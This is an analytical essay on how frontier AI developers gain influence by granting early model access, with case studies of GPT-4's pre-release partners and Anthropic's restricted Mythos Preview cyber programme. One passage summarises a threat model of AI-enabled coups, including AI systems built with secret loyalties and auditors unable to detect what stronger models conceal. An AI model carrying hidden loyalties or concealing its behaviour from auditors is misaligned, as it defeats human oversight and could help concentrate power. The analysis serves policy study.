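# Who gets new AI models first: early access as a source of power for frontier developers

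## How early access can give power to those who grant it

Early access is permission to use an AI model before its developer makes it generally available, or while the developer withholds it from general use. It matters most among frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only a few people may be able to use a new model from one of these companies for weeks or months. The developer's own staff get it first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could, and perhaps never to release some of them. A selected group of outsiders often gets access next, before the public. For example, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart,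 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI).

The partners had the model 13 days before everyone else. A head start lasts from a recipient's first use of a model until others can use it or an equal one, so the partners had a head start only if no equal model was already on sale.

### Who gets in early, and why

The outsiders include launch partners, investors' companies, testers and vetted defenders. Launch partners build products on the model and want them ready on the day of release. Investors' companies get access through ownership ties, such as having invested in the developer or being a start-up in which the developer's own fund holds a stake. Testers from governments and independent groups examine the model's capabilities and risks before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. They include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute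 (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Vetted defenders are security teams and software maintainers who use the model to find and fix weaknesses in systems that many people rely on.

A developer can choose who gets early access in several ways. Under partner access by invitation, it picks the recipients itself and takes no open applications. Under access by verification, anyone may apply, and the developer admits those who pass stated checks of identity and purpose. Since June 2026, US policy has added the trusted partner, an organisation that the government helps choose to receive a powerful model early. Under the same policy, a covered frontier model is one rated in a classified US test as having advanced cyber capabilities. Any of these routes can be one step in a staged release, in which the developer gives the model to successively larger groups.

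Most of the reasons for giving some users early access are ordinary. A small group using the model for real work finds faults before many people depend on it. Releasing a model in stages can give safety researchers more time. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes how OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, one at a time over nine months of 2019 while it did research with outside partners. Developers also have limited computing capacity. Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects frontier models to take up more and more chips, and a developer that cannot serve everyone has to raise the price or turn somebody away.

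Security is the most pressing reason to want early access. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and a model that finds zero-days helps whoever uses it first. If defenders go first, they can patch the flaws before attackers have the same tool. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the months before freely downloadable models catch up with the most capable closed models as preparation time, but defenders without access to those closed models get little out of it.

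These reasons justify limiting early access to a short list, but they don't determine who should be on it. A bank, a hospital group and a cloud provider can each make a fair case for patching first, so somebody has to choose among them.

### The recipient's power and the grantor's

The recipient gains power from the head start. A software company with a better coding model ships products earlier, and a security firm finds flaws that its competitors miss. The advantage can outlast the head start if the recipient uses it to win customers.

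Granting early access gives a developer influence over everyone who hopes to get it, including those who never do. A bank that wants early access to the next model has a reason to keep its complaints about the last one private, or to stay out of a policy fight in which the developer has a stake. The developer doesn't have to ask for this, or even want it. Outside researchers who study the developer's models have the same incentive. This influence leaves little evidence because it consists largely of things people decide not to say or do, so it is easier to look for the conditions that make it possible.

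Early access gives a developer power over those who want it when four conditions hold. The model must be valuable to them. Substitutes must be few, since one organisation has power over another roughly to the extent that the other depends on it for something it cannot get elsewhere. The developer must be free to choose among those who ask, and it must be able to withdraw access afterwards. If any one of these conditions is missing, the developer loses most of its influence.

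The law partly determines how freely a developer can choose who gets early access. A seller can ordinarily pick its customers, but competition law sometimes restricts "refusal to supply", where a firm declines to sell to another firm, often a rival. A developer can also limit its own discretion by publishing its criteria and admitting everyone who meets them. Applicants then have to meet the criteria but don't have to please the company. If the criteria are vague, the developer still has discretion over whom to admit.

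Whether a developer can withdraw access depends on where the model runs. Solaiman points out that a developer can revoke access if it hosts the model on its own servers and limits who may use it. Once other people have the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, the developer can do little to withdraw access. In 2022, Stability AI tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have consistently been ones that users reach only through an interface the developer controls, so frontier developers can usually withdraw access.

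Developers can also depend on the companies to which they give early access. They need capital, chips and paying customers, and a company that supplies these may receive early access in return, which makes it closer to a payment than a favour. Developers also lose money by keeping people out. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in June 2026 that a new model has only a few months of broad sales before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay hurts. On that reasoning, a developer that restricted access to gain influence would lose a lot of money. The argument applies mainly to long exclusions, though, because two weeks of partner access costs a developer very little.

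### What a three-month lag costs

How much a head start is worth depends on how fast models improve and what the recipient does with them. Nardo gives figures for one use, software research and development, taken from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. They measure uplift, which is how many times faster the work goes with AI's help. In the table below, each "factor lost" is the best model's uplift divided by the older model's.

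| Forecast date | Best model | Three months behind | Factor lost | Six months behind | Factor lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2028 | 2.8x | 2x | 1.4 | 1.5x | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 9 | 3.3x | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 20 | 9x | 190 |

The same three-month lag reduces uplift by a factor of about 1.4 at the first date, 9 at the second and 20 at the third. The factor rises because the forecast growth is faster than exponential, which means that the doubling time shrinks and the same lag spans more doublings. These factors correspond to uplift doubling about every six months, then about every four weeks, then about every three weeks. If growth were exponential, with U(T) = U₀·e^(gT), the ratio between the uplift from the best model and from one δ months older would be U(T)/U(T − δ) = e^(gδ). This ratio doesn't depend on the date T, so a three-month lag would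 always reduce uplift by the same factor.

Taken literally, these figures mean that a team with the best model in February 2029 would do in one month the software research that takes seven years without AI. In the same month, a team three months behind would do nine months' worth. Even a 13-day lead, the time between partners and the public getting Gemini 4 Argon, would make research about 5 per cent faster in June 2028 and more than 50 per cent faster in May 2029, if growth is even within each three-month period.

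These forecasts are rough, and Nardo puts question marks after the two lagged figures for June 2028. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap for most outsiders, because they work in fields where AI speeds things up less than it does in software research. The table should be discounted further here because it compares a developer's own staff with people outside, and a company with early access is somewhere between the two. Nardo lists five things that can separate insiders from outsiders: the developer never releasing the model, a late release, safeguards that block some requests, prices and usage limits, and the lack of any way to train the model further for one's own task. A launch partner with a tight usage cap avoids the delay but can still use the model much less than the developer's engineers can.

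The table's first row corresponds to a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for it was mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November, the same group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone Nardo's table dates to February 2029. If the curve keeps its shape, its steep part comes more than a year sooner.

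Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly owing to AI. The most aggressive version of the forecasting model, run less than three months earlier, had given a chance of under 4 per cent to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. That is a reason to expect damaging lags sooner, but also to have less confidence in the specific figures for 2029.

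### How quickly others catch up

However, there is a good deal of evidence that head starts are short. A head start lasts at most until an open-weight model catches up, because anyone can download and run such a model and no developer can refuse it to anybody. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a single benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier open-weight flagships, Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at launch and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

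Those figures are probably somewhat low for judging early access, because Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and recipients with early access start before then. The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

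The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and no open-weight model had matched it half a year later. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

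AISI had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks testing particular skills, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February. The seven-month figure came from attacks on simulated networks that a model has to carry out from start to finish, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, though probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

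Closed rivals arrive much sooner. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and scored within three points of it. The leading models were just as close in general capability in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch AI's index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. By Epoch AI's figures, a gap of eight points corresponds to about four months, so three points is about six weeks. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been on public release since the start of September. A company that Google left off its partner list could therefore buy an equally capable model elsewhere on the day the partners got access, so by this measure their 13 days of early access gave them no head start.

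So the condition that there are few substitutes often isn't met for general work. It is much more likely to be met for a dangerous specialised capability, if every developer that has the capability restricts access to it. A refused applicant then has to persuade another developer or wait for an open-weight model.

Developers release new models often. Claude Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Claude Fable 5, about as long as the best open-weight model needs to catch up. An organisation denied early access to one model therefore catches up just as the developer is deciding who gets early access to the next. If the developer excludes it every time, waiting leaves the organisation permanently three months behind, and the developer can offer or withhold early access several times a year.

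### From gated release to exclusive access

Writers on AI had connected model release with power well before these programmes. Solaiman (2023) placed release methods on a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with staged and gated access in between. In this account, more open releases spread power beyond a few well-resourced companies but make misuse harder to control. Large companies had moved towards closed releases since GPT-2. Solaiman considered gated access a useful but imperfect barrier against high-risk uses, though it still leaves critical decisions to the organisation that controls access.

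Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, takes the argument about power much further, describing how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It names three risk factors. Leaders might replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies then adopt. Or a few people might gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

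If everyone had advanced AI capabilities, different actors could keep one another in check. Forethought expects this balance to fail both between AI projects and within them. Rising costs, government centralisation and the advantage of whoever first automates AI research could leave only one or a few projects at the frontier. Within those projects, chief executives or officials could demand unrestricted use for themselves, and once AI systems do the research, few other people may need access. Developers already use models internally for months before release, and when progress speeds up, the same delay could create an enormous gap in capability between insiders and everyone else. Outside auditors with weaker models might then be unable to detect what a stronger system conceals.

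It is uncertain how far developers will restrict access to their models. Stix and colleagues argue that developers may cut back outside release because a company that uses its best model to automate its own research can pull further ahead of its competitors. In July 2026, Nardo thought it plausible, with a probability of perhaps 10 per cent, that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. Developers have since put more models on general sale, as one would expect from Ball's point about revenue. They would have less reason to sell a model if they came to earn more by using it themselves.

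Forethought recommends that developers share capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders, and giving selected partners early access looks like a step towards that. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive security work. *The coup that arrived early*, a LessWrong essay, objects that this still leaves a small coalition in control of abilities of a kind Forethought calls coup-enabling, whatever anyone intends.

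The objection goes too far in one respect. Forethought had in mind systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. A group of organisations with separate owners and interests is also a better safeguard than one executive's inner circle. But that safeguard depends on the organisations being independent of the developer, and recipients who got their access from the developer, and can lose it, are badly placed to act as a check. Sharing access more widely reduces the first kind of power, the recipient's head start over everyone else, but can leave the developer's influence unchanged.

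Early-access schemes differ enough in these respects that each needs examining on its facts. Five questions allow a comparison:

- Who chose the recipients? It may have been the developer alone, a government, or the two together.
- By what rule did they choose? A published test that anyone can take leaves less room for favour than a private judgement.
- What did the recipients gain? This covers the length of the head start, measured against the best substitute, and what they could do with the model in that time.
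- What did the chooser gain? Money and useful feedback count here, and so do goodwill and silence.
- What could those left out do? They might have been able to apply, appeal, sue or buy from a rival, or they might only have been able to wait.

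## GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023: Microsoft, portfolio companies and launch partners

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released the model on 14 March 2023. In the roughly seven months between, OpenAI tested GPT-4, trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and let a small number of outsiders use it.

Those outsiders had a head start because nobody else could buy an equal model. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's launch post, reports that the model scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass before they can practise. GPT-3.5, the model behind the existing ChatGPT, scored around the bottom 10 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent and GPT-3.5 scored 70 per cent. The partners who received Gemini 4 Argon in 2026 did not have a comparable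 performance advantage.

### Who had the model before release

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gives the earliest date for access to GPT-4. He told Fortune (2023) that he got access in July, and his account in *Impromptu*, the book he wrote with GPT-4, also begins in July 2022. That is slightly before training ended, so he either used an unfinished version or misremembered the month. He sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft for more than three years, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission. He left OpenAI's board in early March 2023.

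In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4. It eventually used more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and healthcare. OpenAI chose them for their research or experience in areas it considered risky. It acknowledged that this favoured people with higher education or industry experience, mostly with ties to English-speaking Western countries. In its launch post, OpenAI gave no comparable criteria for choosing companies.

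Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied its computing. On release day it confirmed that the preview of its new Bing search engine had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4* reported that this had been largely assumed but not confirmed. Members of the public had therefore been using GPT-4 since early February without being told. Microsoft's engineers must have had it even earlier to build the product.

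Digital Trends lists six launch partners: the bank Morgan Stanley, the education non-profit Khan Academy, the language app Duolingo, the payments company Stripe, the government of Iceland, and Be My Eyes, an app for blind people. Several had features ready to show, which implies they had been working with the model for some time. Be My Eyes had started testing an assistant with a small group of employees in early February, according to OpenAI's customer story *Be My Eyes*.

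Accounts differ on when Casetext, a legal-software company, got access to GPT-4. Executives at Thomson Reuters, which later bought Casetext, put the date as early as the first half of 2022, according to LawNext's *As Thomson Reuters Explains Its Acquisition of Casetext, Some Investors Seem Uncertain* (2023). That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own dates, since it didn't finish training GPT-4 until August 2022. According to Legaltech Hub's *Impact on the Market of Thomson Reuters’ Casetext Acquisition*, Casetext was adapting the model for lawyers from six months before release, or about September 2022, which fits better.

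| Recipient | Earliest dated use | Time before release | Relationship with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reid Hoffman | July 2022 | About 8 months | Board member |
| Expert testers | From August 2022 | Up to 7 months | Recruits for safety testing |
| Casetext | About September 2022 | About 6 months | Business customer |
| Microsoft, in the Bing preview | Early February 2023 | 5 weeks | Investor and cloud provider |
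| Be My Eyes | Early February 2023 | 5 to 6 weeks | Launch partner |

Companies with early access to GPT-4 kept their head start after release day. Anyone who paid for ChatGPT Plus could talk to the model, up to a usage cap. But a company that wanted to put GPT-4 inside its own product needed the API, the interface through which software calls the model, and had to join a waiting list for it. OpenAI expected a severe shortage of computing capacity and planned to admit developers gradually. It held back image input even longer. The launch post describes work with a single partner on that feature, evidently Be My Eyes, whose chief executive saw it as "an enormous commercial opportunity" as well as a benefit to blind people.

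Companies left off the early list could do little. Before March 2023, they could not apply for a model OpenAI had not announced. Afterwards, they could wait for the API, or build on GPT-3.5 and switch later. Researchers studying AI's effects on society could also apply for subsidised access.

### A fund that offered early access with its money

OpenAI had already made early access part of an investment offer. The OpenAI Startup Fund had $100 million, and Microsoft was one of its investors. Companies the fund selected would receive computing resources from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and early access to new OpenAI systems, according to GPT-3 Demo's directory entry *OpenAI Startup Fund*.

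If early access makes a start-up more valuable, the stake held by the developer's fund also becomes more valuable. If the fund owned 5 per cent of a company that sold for $650 million, as Casetext did, it would receive $32.5 million, nearly a third of the $100 million it had to invest. A developer with such stakes has a financial reason to give its best models to its portfolio companies first, and a start-up has a reason to prefer the fund's money to the same amount from another investor.

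The computing was also valuable because it was scarce. By late 2023, AI developers were waiting months to rent specialised chips from the large cloud companies, and one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. Microsoft later gave founders connected with OpenAI's Startup Fund access to such chips during a private preview. It made the same offer to founders connected with several other investors and start-up programmes, including Y Combinator.

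Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, is commonly described as one of the fund's companies. Legaltech Hub counts Casetext's CoCounsel among the first two legal assistants built on GPT-4, and the other was presumably Harvey. Allen & Overy, a large law firm, introduced Harvey firm-wide in February 2023, the month before GPT-4's release, when most software companies could not yet join the waiting list for the model.

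Casetext, which competed with Harvey for the same customers, also got the model early, and LawNext's account of the Casetext purchase mentions no investment by OpenAI. This makes Harvey's early access look less like favouritism. An investment from the fund may have helped a company get early access, but it doesn't seem to have been required.

### What Thomson Reuters paid for

Casetext is the clearest example of a company making money from early access to GPT-4. It launched CoCounsel around the start of March 2023. In late June, about three and a half months after GPT-4's release, Thomson Reuters agreed to buy the company for $650 million in cash. Thomson Reuters (2023) announced that the deal closed on 17 August.

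Casetext was an established company with more to offer than a clever use of GPT-4. When Thomson Reuters announced the deal, it said Casetext was founded in 2013, had 104 employees, and served more than 10,000 law firms and corporate legal departments. Casetext also had a long-standing legal research product, which Legal Dive mentions alongside CoCounsel. But Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, described its initial revenue as limited, and the executives declined to give a figure. The price was $6.25 million per employee.

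Some of Thomson Reuters's investors asked why it hadn't built a product like Casetext's itself. Its executives answered that early access had given Casetext's staff time to learn how GPT-4 behaved, design uses for it and work out how to instruct it. David Wong, the chief product officer, pointed to eight prompts for legal tasks such as reviewing documents and searching databases. Thomson Reuters had not begun to develop some of these prompts.

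To estimate how much of the $650 million the head start can explain, we first need to subtract the value of Casetext's older business. Casetext's revenue was not public, so the following figures are only an illustration. If it had 10,000 customers paying an average of *p* dollars a year, and a buyer would have paid ten times annual revenue for the business without GPT-4, the older business would have been worth 100,000*p* dollars. The rest of the price would have been for everything connected with GPT-4.

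| Average customer's annual payment | Value of older business | Remainder of price | Share of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $100 million | $550 million | 85% |
| $2,000 | $200 million | $450 million | 69% |
| $4,000 | $400 million | $250 million | 38% |

Even on the last assumption, a quarter of a billion dollars remains. Early access does not explain all of it, because Thomson Reuters was also buying a skilled team and a working product, and it expected CoCounsel's sales to grow quickly. Prompts are written instructions, so a competent team with access to GPT-4 could probably have written its own within months.

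Early access was not enough by itself, either. When investors asked why Thomson Reuters hadn't chosen Harvey, the executives cited both Casetext's head start with GPT-4 and its years of work with legal research data. The data itself can't have been worth much to Thomson Reuters, which Wong said had a larger and more sophisticated collection. The company lacked people who had already combined GPT-4 with an authoritative body of law. Casetext's staff had that experience because they had both the model and the data, so the price can't be divided between the two.

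The head start probably mattered most for timing. If another legal-software company had started work on the day of GPT-4's release and needed the same six months, it would have had a product in mid-September, about 11 weeks after the Thomson Reuters deal. Without early access, Casetext would still have been developing its product in June, like everyone else. It might still have sold for a good price later, but Thomson Reuters would have had more companies to choose from.

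Casetext would therefore probably have sold for much less without the head start, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars less, but its earlier business made the head start so valuable. Even this is uncertain, because the executives were defending a large purchase to sceptical shareholders and had good reason to emphasise the one thing about Casetext that Thomson Reuters could no longer obtain for itself.

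Giving Casetext early access also benefited OpenAI, because Casetext helped to produce some of OpenAI's best publicity. The bar exam was the launch post's leading example of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and the reference attached to the exam results lists two Casetext employees and two researchers from Stanford's centre for legal technology.

### What the cloud companies obtained by contract

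Microsoft's early access to GPT-4 was part of a much larger relationship with OpenAI. FTC staff examined that relationship and two similar ones, Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Publicly reported investments across the three came to about $24 billion, including $13.75 billion from Microsoft. In January 2024 the agency ordered the five companies to hand over internal documents, and it published the staff's findings a year later.

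Some contracts gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment. Others required parity, meaning the developer had to treat the cloud company at least as well as it treated other cloud providers or its own direct customers. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also could not attract customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there. One cloud company said its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time as the developer's own customers.

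A parity clause prevents the developer from delaying the cloud company's access, though it doesn't give the cloud company a head start over the developer's own customers. The developer therefore loses much of its freedom to choose, which is one of the conditions for gaining power from early access. Other cloud companies have no such protection, and several partnerships also restricted the developer's ability to share benefits with them.

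FTC staff found that multiple partnerships gave cloud companies finished models and access to core technology, in some cases with rights to test that technology or sell products based on it. The documents also described access to model specifications and development methods. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, and one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. These rights seem much more important than the five weeks during which Bing ran on an unreleased GPT-4, because a company that learns how to build a frontier model may eventually not need access to another company's models.

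All three cloud companies also develop models that may compete with those of their partners. FTC staff therefore worried that confidential technical and business information could give the cloud companies an advantage over companies outside the partnerships. The staff didn't establish that this had happened or make any finding about whether anyone had broken the law, and they treated the effect on competition as outside the study's scope. Redactions hide which company agreed to many of the terms, so we can't assume the strictest ones apply to Microsoft and OpenAI.

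The commissioners disagreed about how much to infer from the findings. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because the company documents added valuable information about how the partnerships worked. But he and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected to the section on possible consequences, which they considered speculation based on a quick study of only three partnerships. Their objection did not concern the contract terms. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025), still considered the report's significance under the new administration uncertain.

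### Favouritism or product testing

There is good evidence that money and personal connections helped people get GPT-4 early. Hoffman was on OpenAI's board, Microsoft was its largest known investor, and the Startup Fund promised early access to the companies it backed. Companies without such connections had no public way to apply before March 2023. OpenAI chose early users in private, and much of the public did not learn who had been using GPT-4 until it went on sale.

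Microsoft had in effect got its access in exchange for money and computing power. The Startup Fund also offered access as part of a deal, but there the start-up was the weaker party. An early-stage company has little to bargain with if the fund's owner also controls the model its product depends on.

The launch partners fit the product-testing explanation much better. They included a government, a non-profit and an app for blind people, which had no obvious ties to OpenAI's investors. Their trials of GPT-4 on very different tasks gave OpenAI useful feedback, and showing the results on release day brought it favourable publicity. Any software company would want both from its first customers, and OpenAI had too little computing capacity to serve everyone, so it had to begin with a short list.

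Anyone, including rivals, could pay to use GPT-4 in ChatGPT from the first day, but when companies could build products with it depended on the API waiting list. OpenAI later offered the GPT-4 API on its product page without mentioning a waiting list. Waiting a few months probably did most companies little harm. In legal software, where a large buyer was looking for a team with GPT-4 experience, a company that waited could miss the chance to be bought.

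On balance, ordinary product testing explains most of the list, while investor privileges explain Microsoft's place on it and the terms of the Startup Fund. Casetext is the best evidence against a stronger charge of favouritism, because OpenAI gave it early access even though it competed directly with a company commonly associated with OpenAI's fund. Yet OpenAI helped decide which legal-software companies reached the market first, and it had no public rule by which a company it turned down could have shown that it deserved the model as much as Casetext did.

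## Project Glasswing: Anthropic chooses who may use Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the general public. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that it gave access only to selected organisations, and only for security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had limited GPT-4 to a small group for some months before selling it to everyone.

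The security industry had known for two weeks that such a model existed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post about it public in March. After Fortune reported this, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable fell by 5 to 11 per cent because investors feared that AI would replace conventional security products. Anthropic's published list of partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks but none of the other five.

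### The list and the terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to Claude Mythos to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

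Anthropic gave partners access to Claude Mythos by invitation. It described the kind of organisation it wanted but published no criteria that a company could use to check whether it qualified. Only maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, could apply.

Partners could use Claude Mythos to search for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to scan source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests (simulated attacks). It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of up to $2 million for each of about 50 organisations, which is trivial for Microsoft but a large sum for a small foundation. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic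 also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

The duty to share findings was loose. Partners would exchange information and good practice "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days. The launch announcement set no security requirements for partners, but organisations that joined in June had to meet some before they got the model.

### Anthropic's case for holding the model back

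Anthropic began its argument with the flaws the model had already found. In a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

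The software developer Simon Willison checked the OpenBSD example in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). He traced a repair dated 25 March 2026 to the relevant code and found that the lines around it were indeed 27 years old. He also highlighted an experiment in which Anthropic's models tried to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for weaknesses in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

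Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every developer was pursuing. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic also thought that no company, itself included, could yet make such a model safe to sell. A defender and an attacker may both ask for the weak points in the same piece of code, so a safeguard that reliably stops the attacker will often stop the defender too. Defence is also slow, because somebody has to find a flaw, write a patch and get millions of users to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Giving the model first to those who maintain the most widely used software would give them months to patch flaws before its capabilities spread, and each patch would protect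 everyone who used that software.

Most of this argument holds up well, but its last step works only if people can repair flaws about as fast as the model finds them.

### What the partners found, and how much they fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, with most partners finding hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

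Anthropic gave no breakdown of how partners had checked the 10,000. It disclosed more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, where outside security firms did most of the checking.

| Stage of the open-source scan | High- or critical-severity flaws |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, of any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
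| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Reviewers thus confirmed 62 per cent of the flaws they assessed as both real and serious. If the partners' figure contained the same share of errors, it would fall to about 6,200, which is still a great many. (The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent on before anyone had assessed them, at the maintainers' request.)

Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched only 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. In its May update, Anthropic had said that it counted so few patches because most of the usual 90 days for repairs had yet to pass and because it was probably missing patches that maintainers had made without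 announcing them. It also accepted that the model was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers.

The same head start was more useful to Microsoft or Cisco than to many of the open-source projects their products depend on. A large company can assign engineers to repair its code, but a volunteer who maintains a free library has to fit the repairs in around a job.

### Was Mythos Preview such a large advance?

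Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

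The UK government's AISI also found a step up over earlier models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that AI cyber capabilities were already improving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on one of AISI's simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws, because benchmarks no longer separated the best models. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded high and critical flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the companies had also started spending far more on looking, partly with Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The strongest counter-example was curl, a data-transfer program that its maintainers had reportedly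 already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so most companies could expect the model to find more in their own software. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

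These findings are stronger evidence for withholding the model than for the value of being on the list. The jump in exploitation would have helped attackers, but a defender mostly needs to find flaws. A company that Anthropic left out could have done much of that with models already on sale, if it was willing to pay. Palo Alto Networks, which had Mythos Preview, credited "frontier models" in general, including OpenAI's, with doing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

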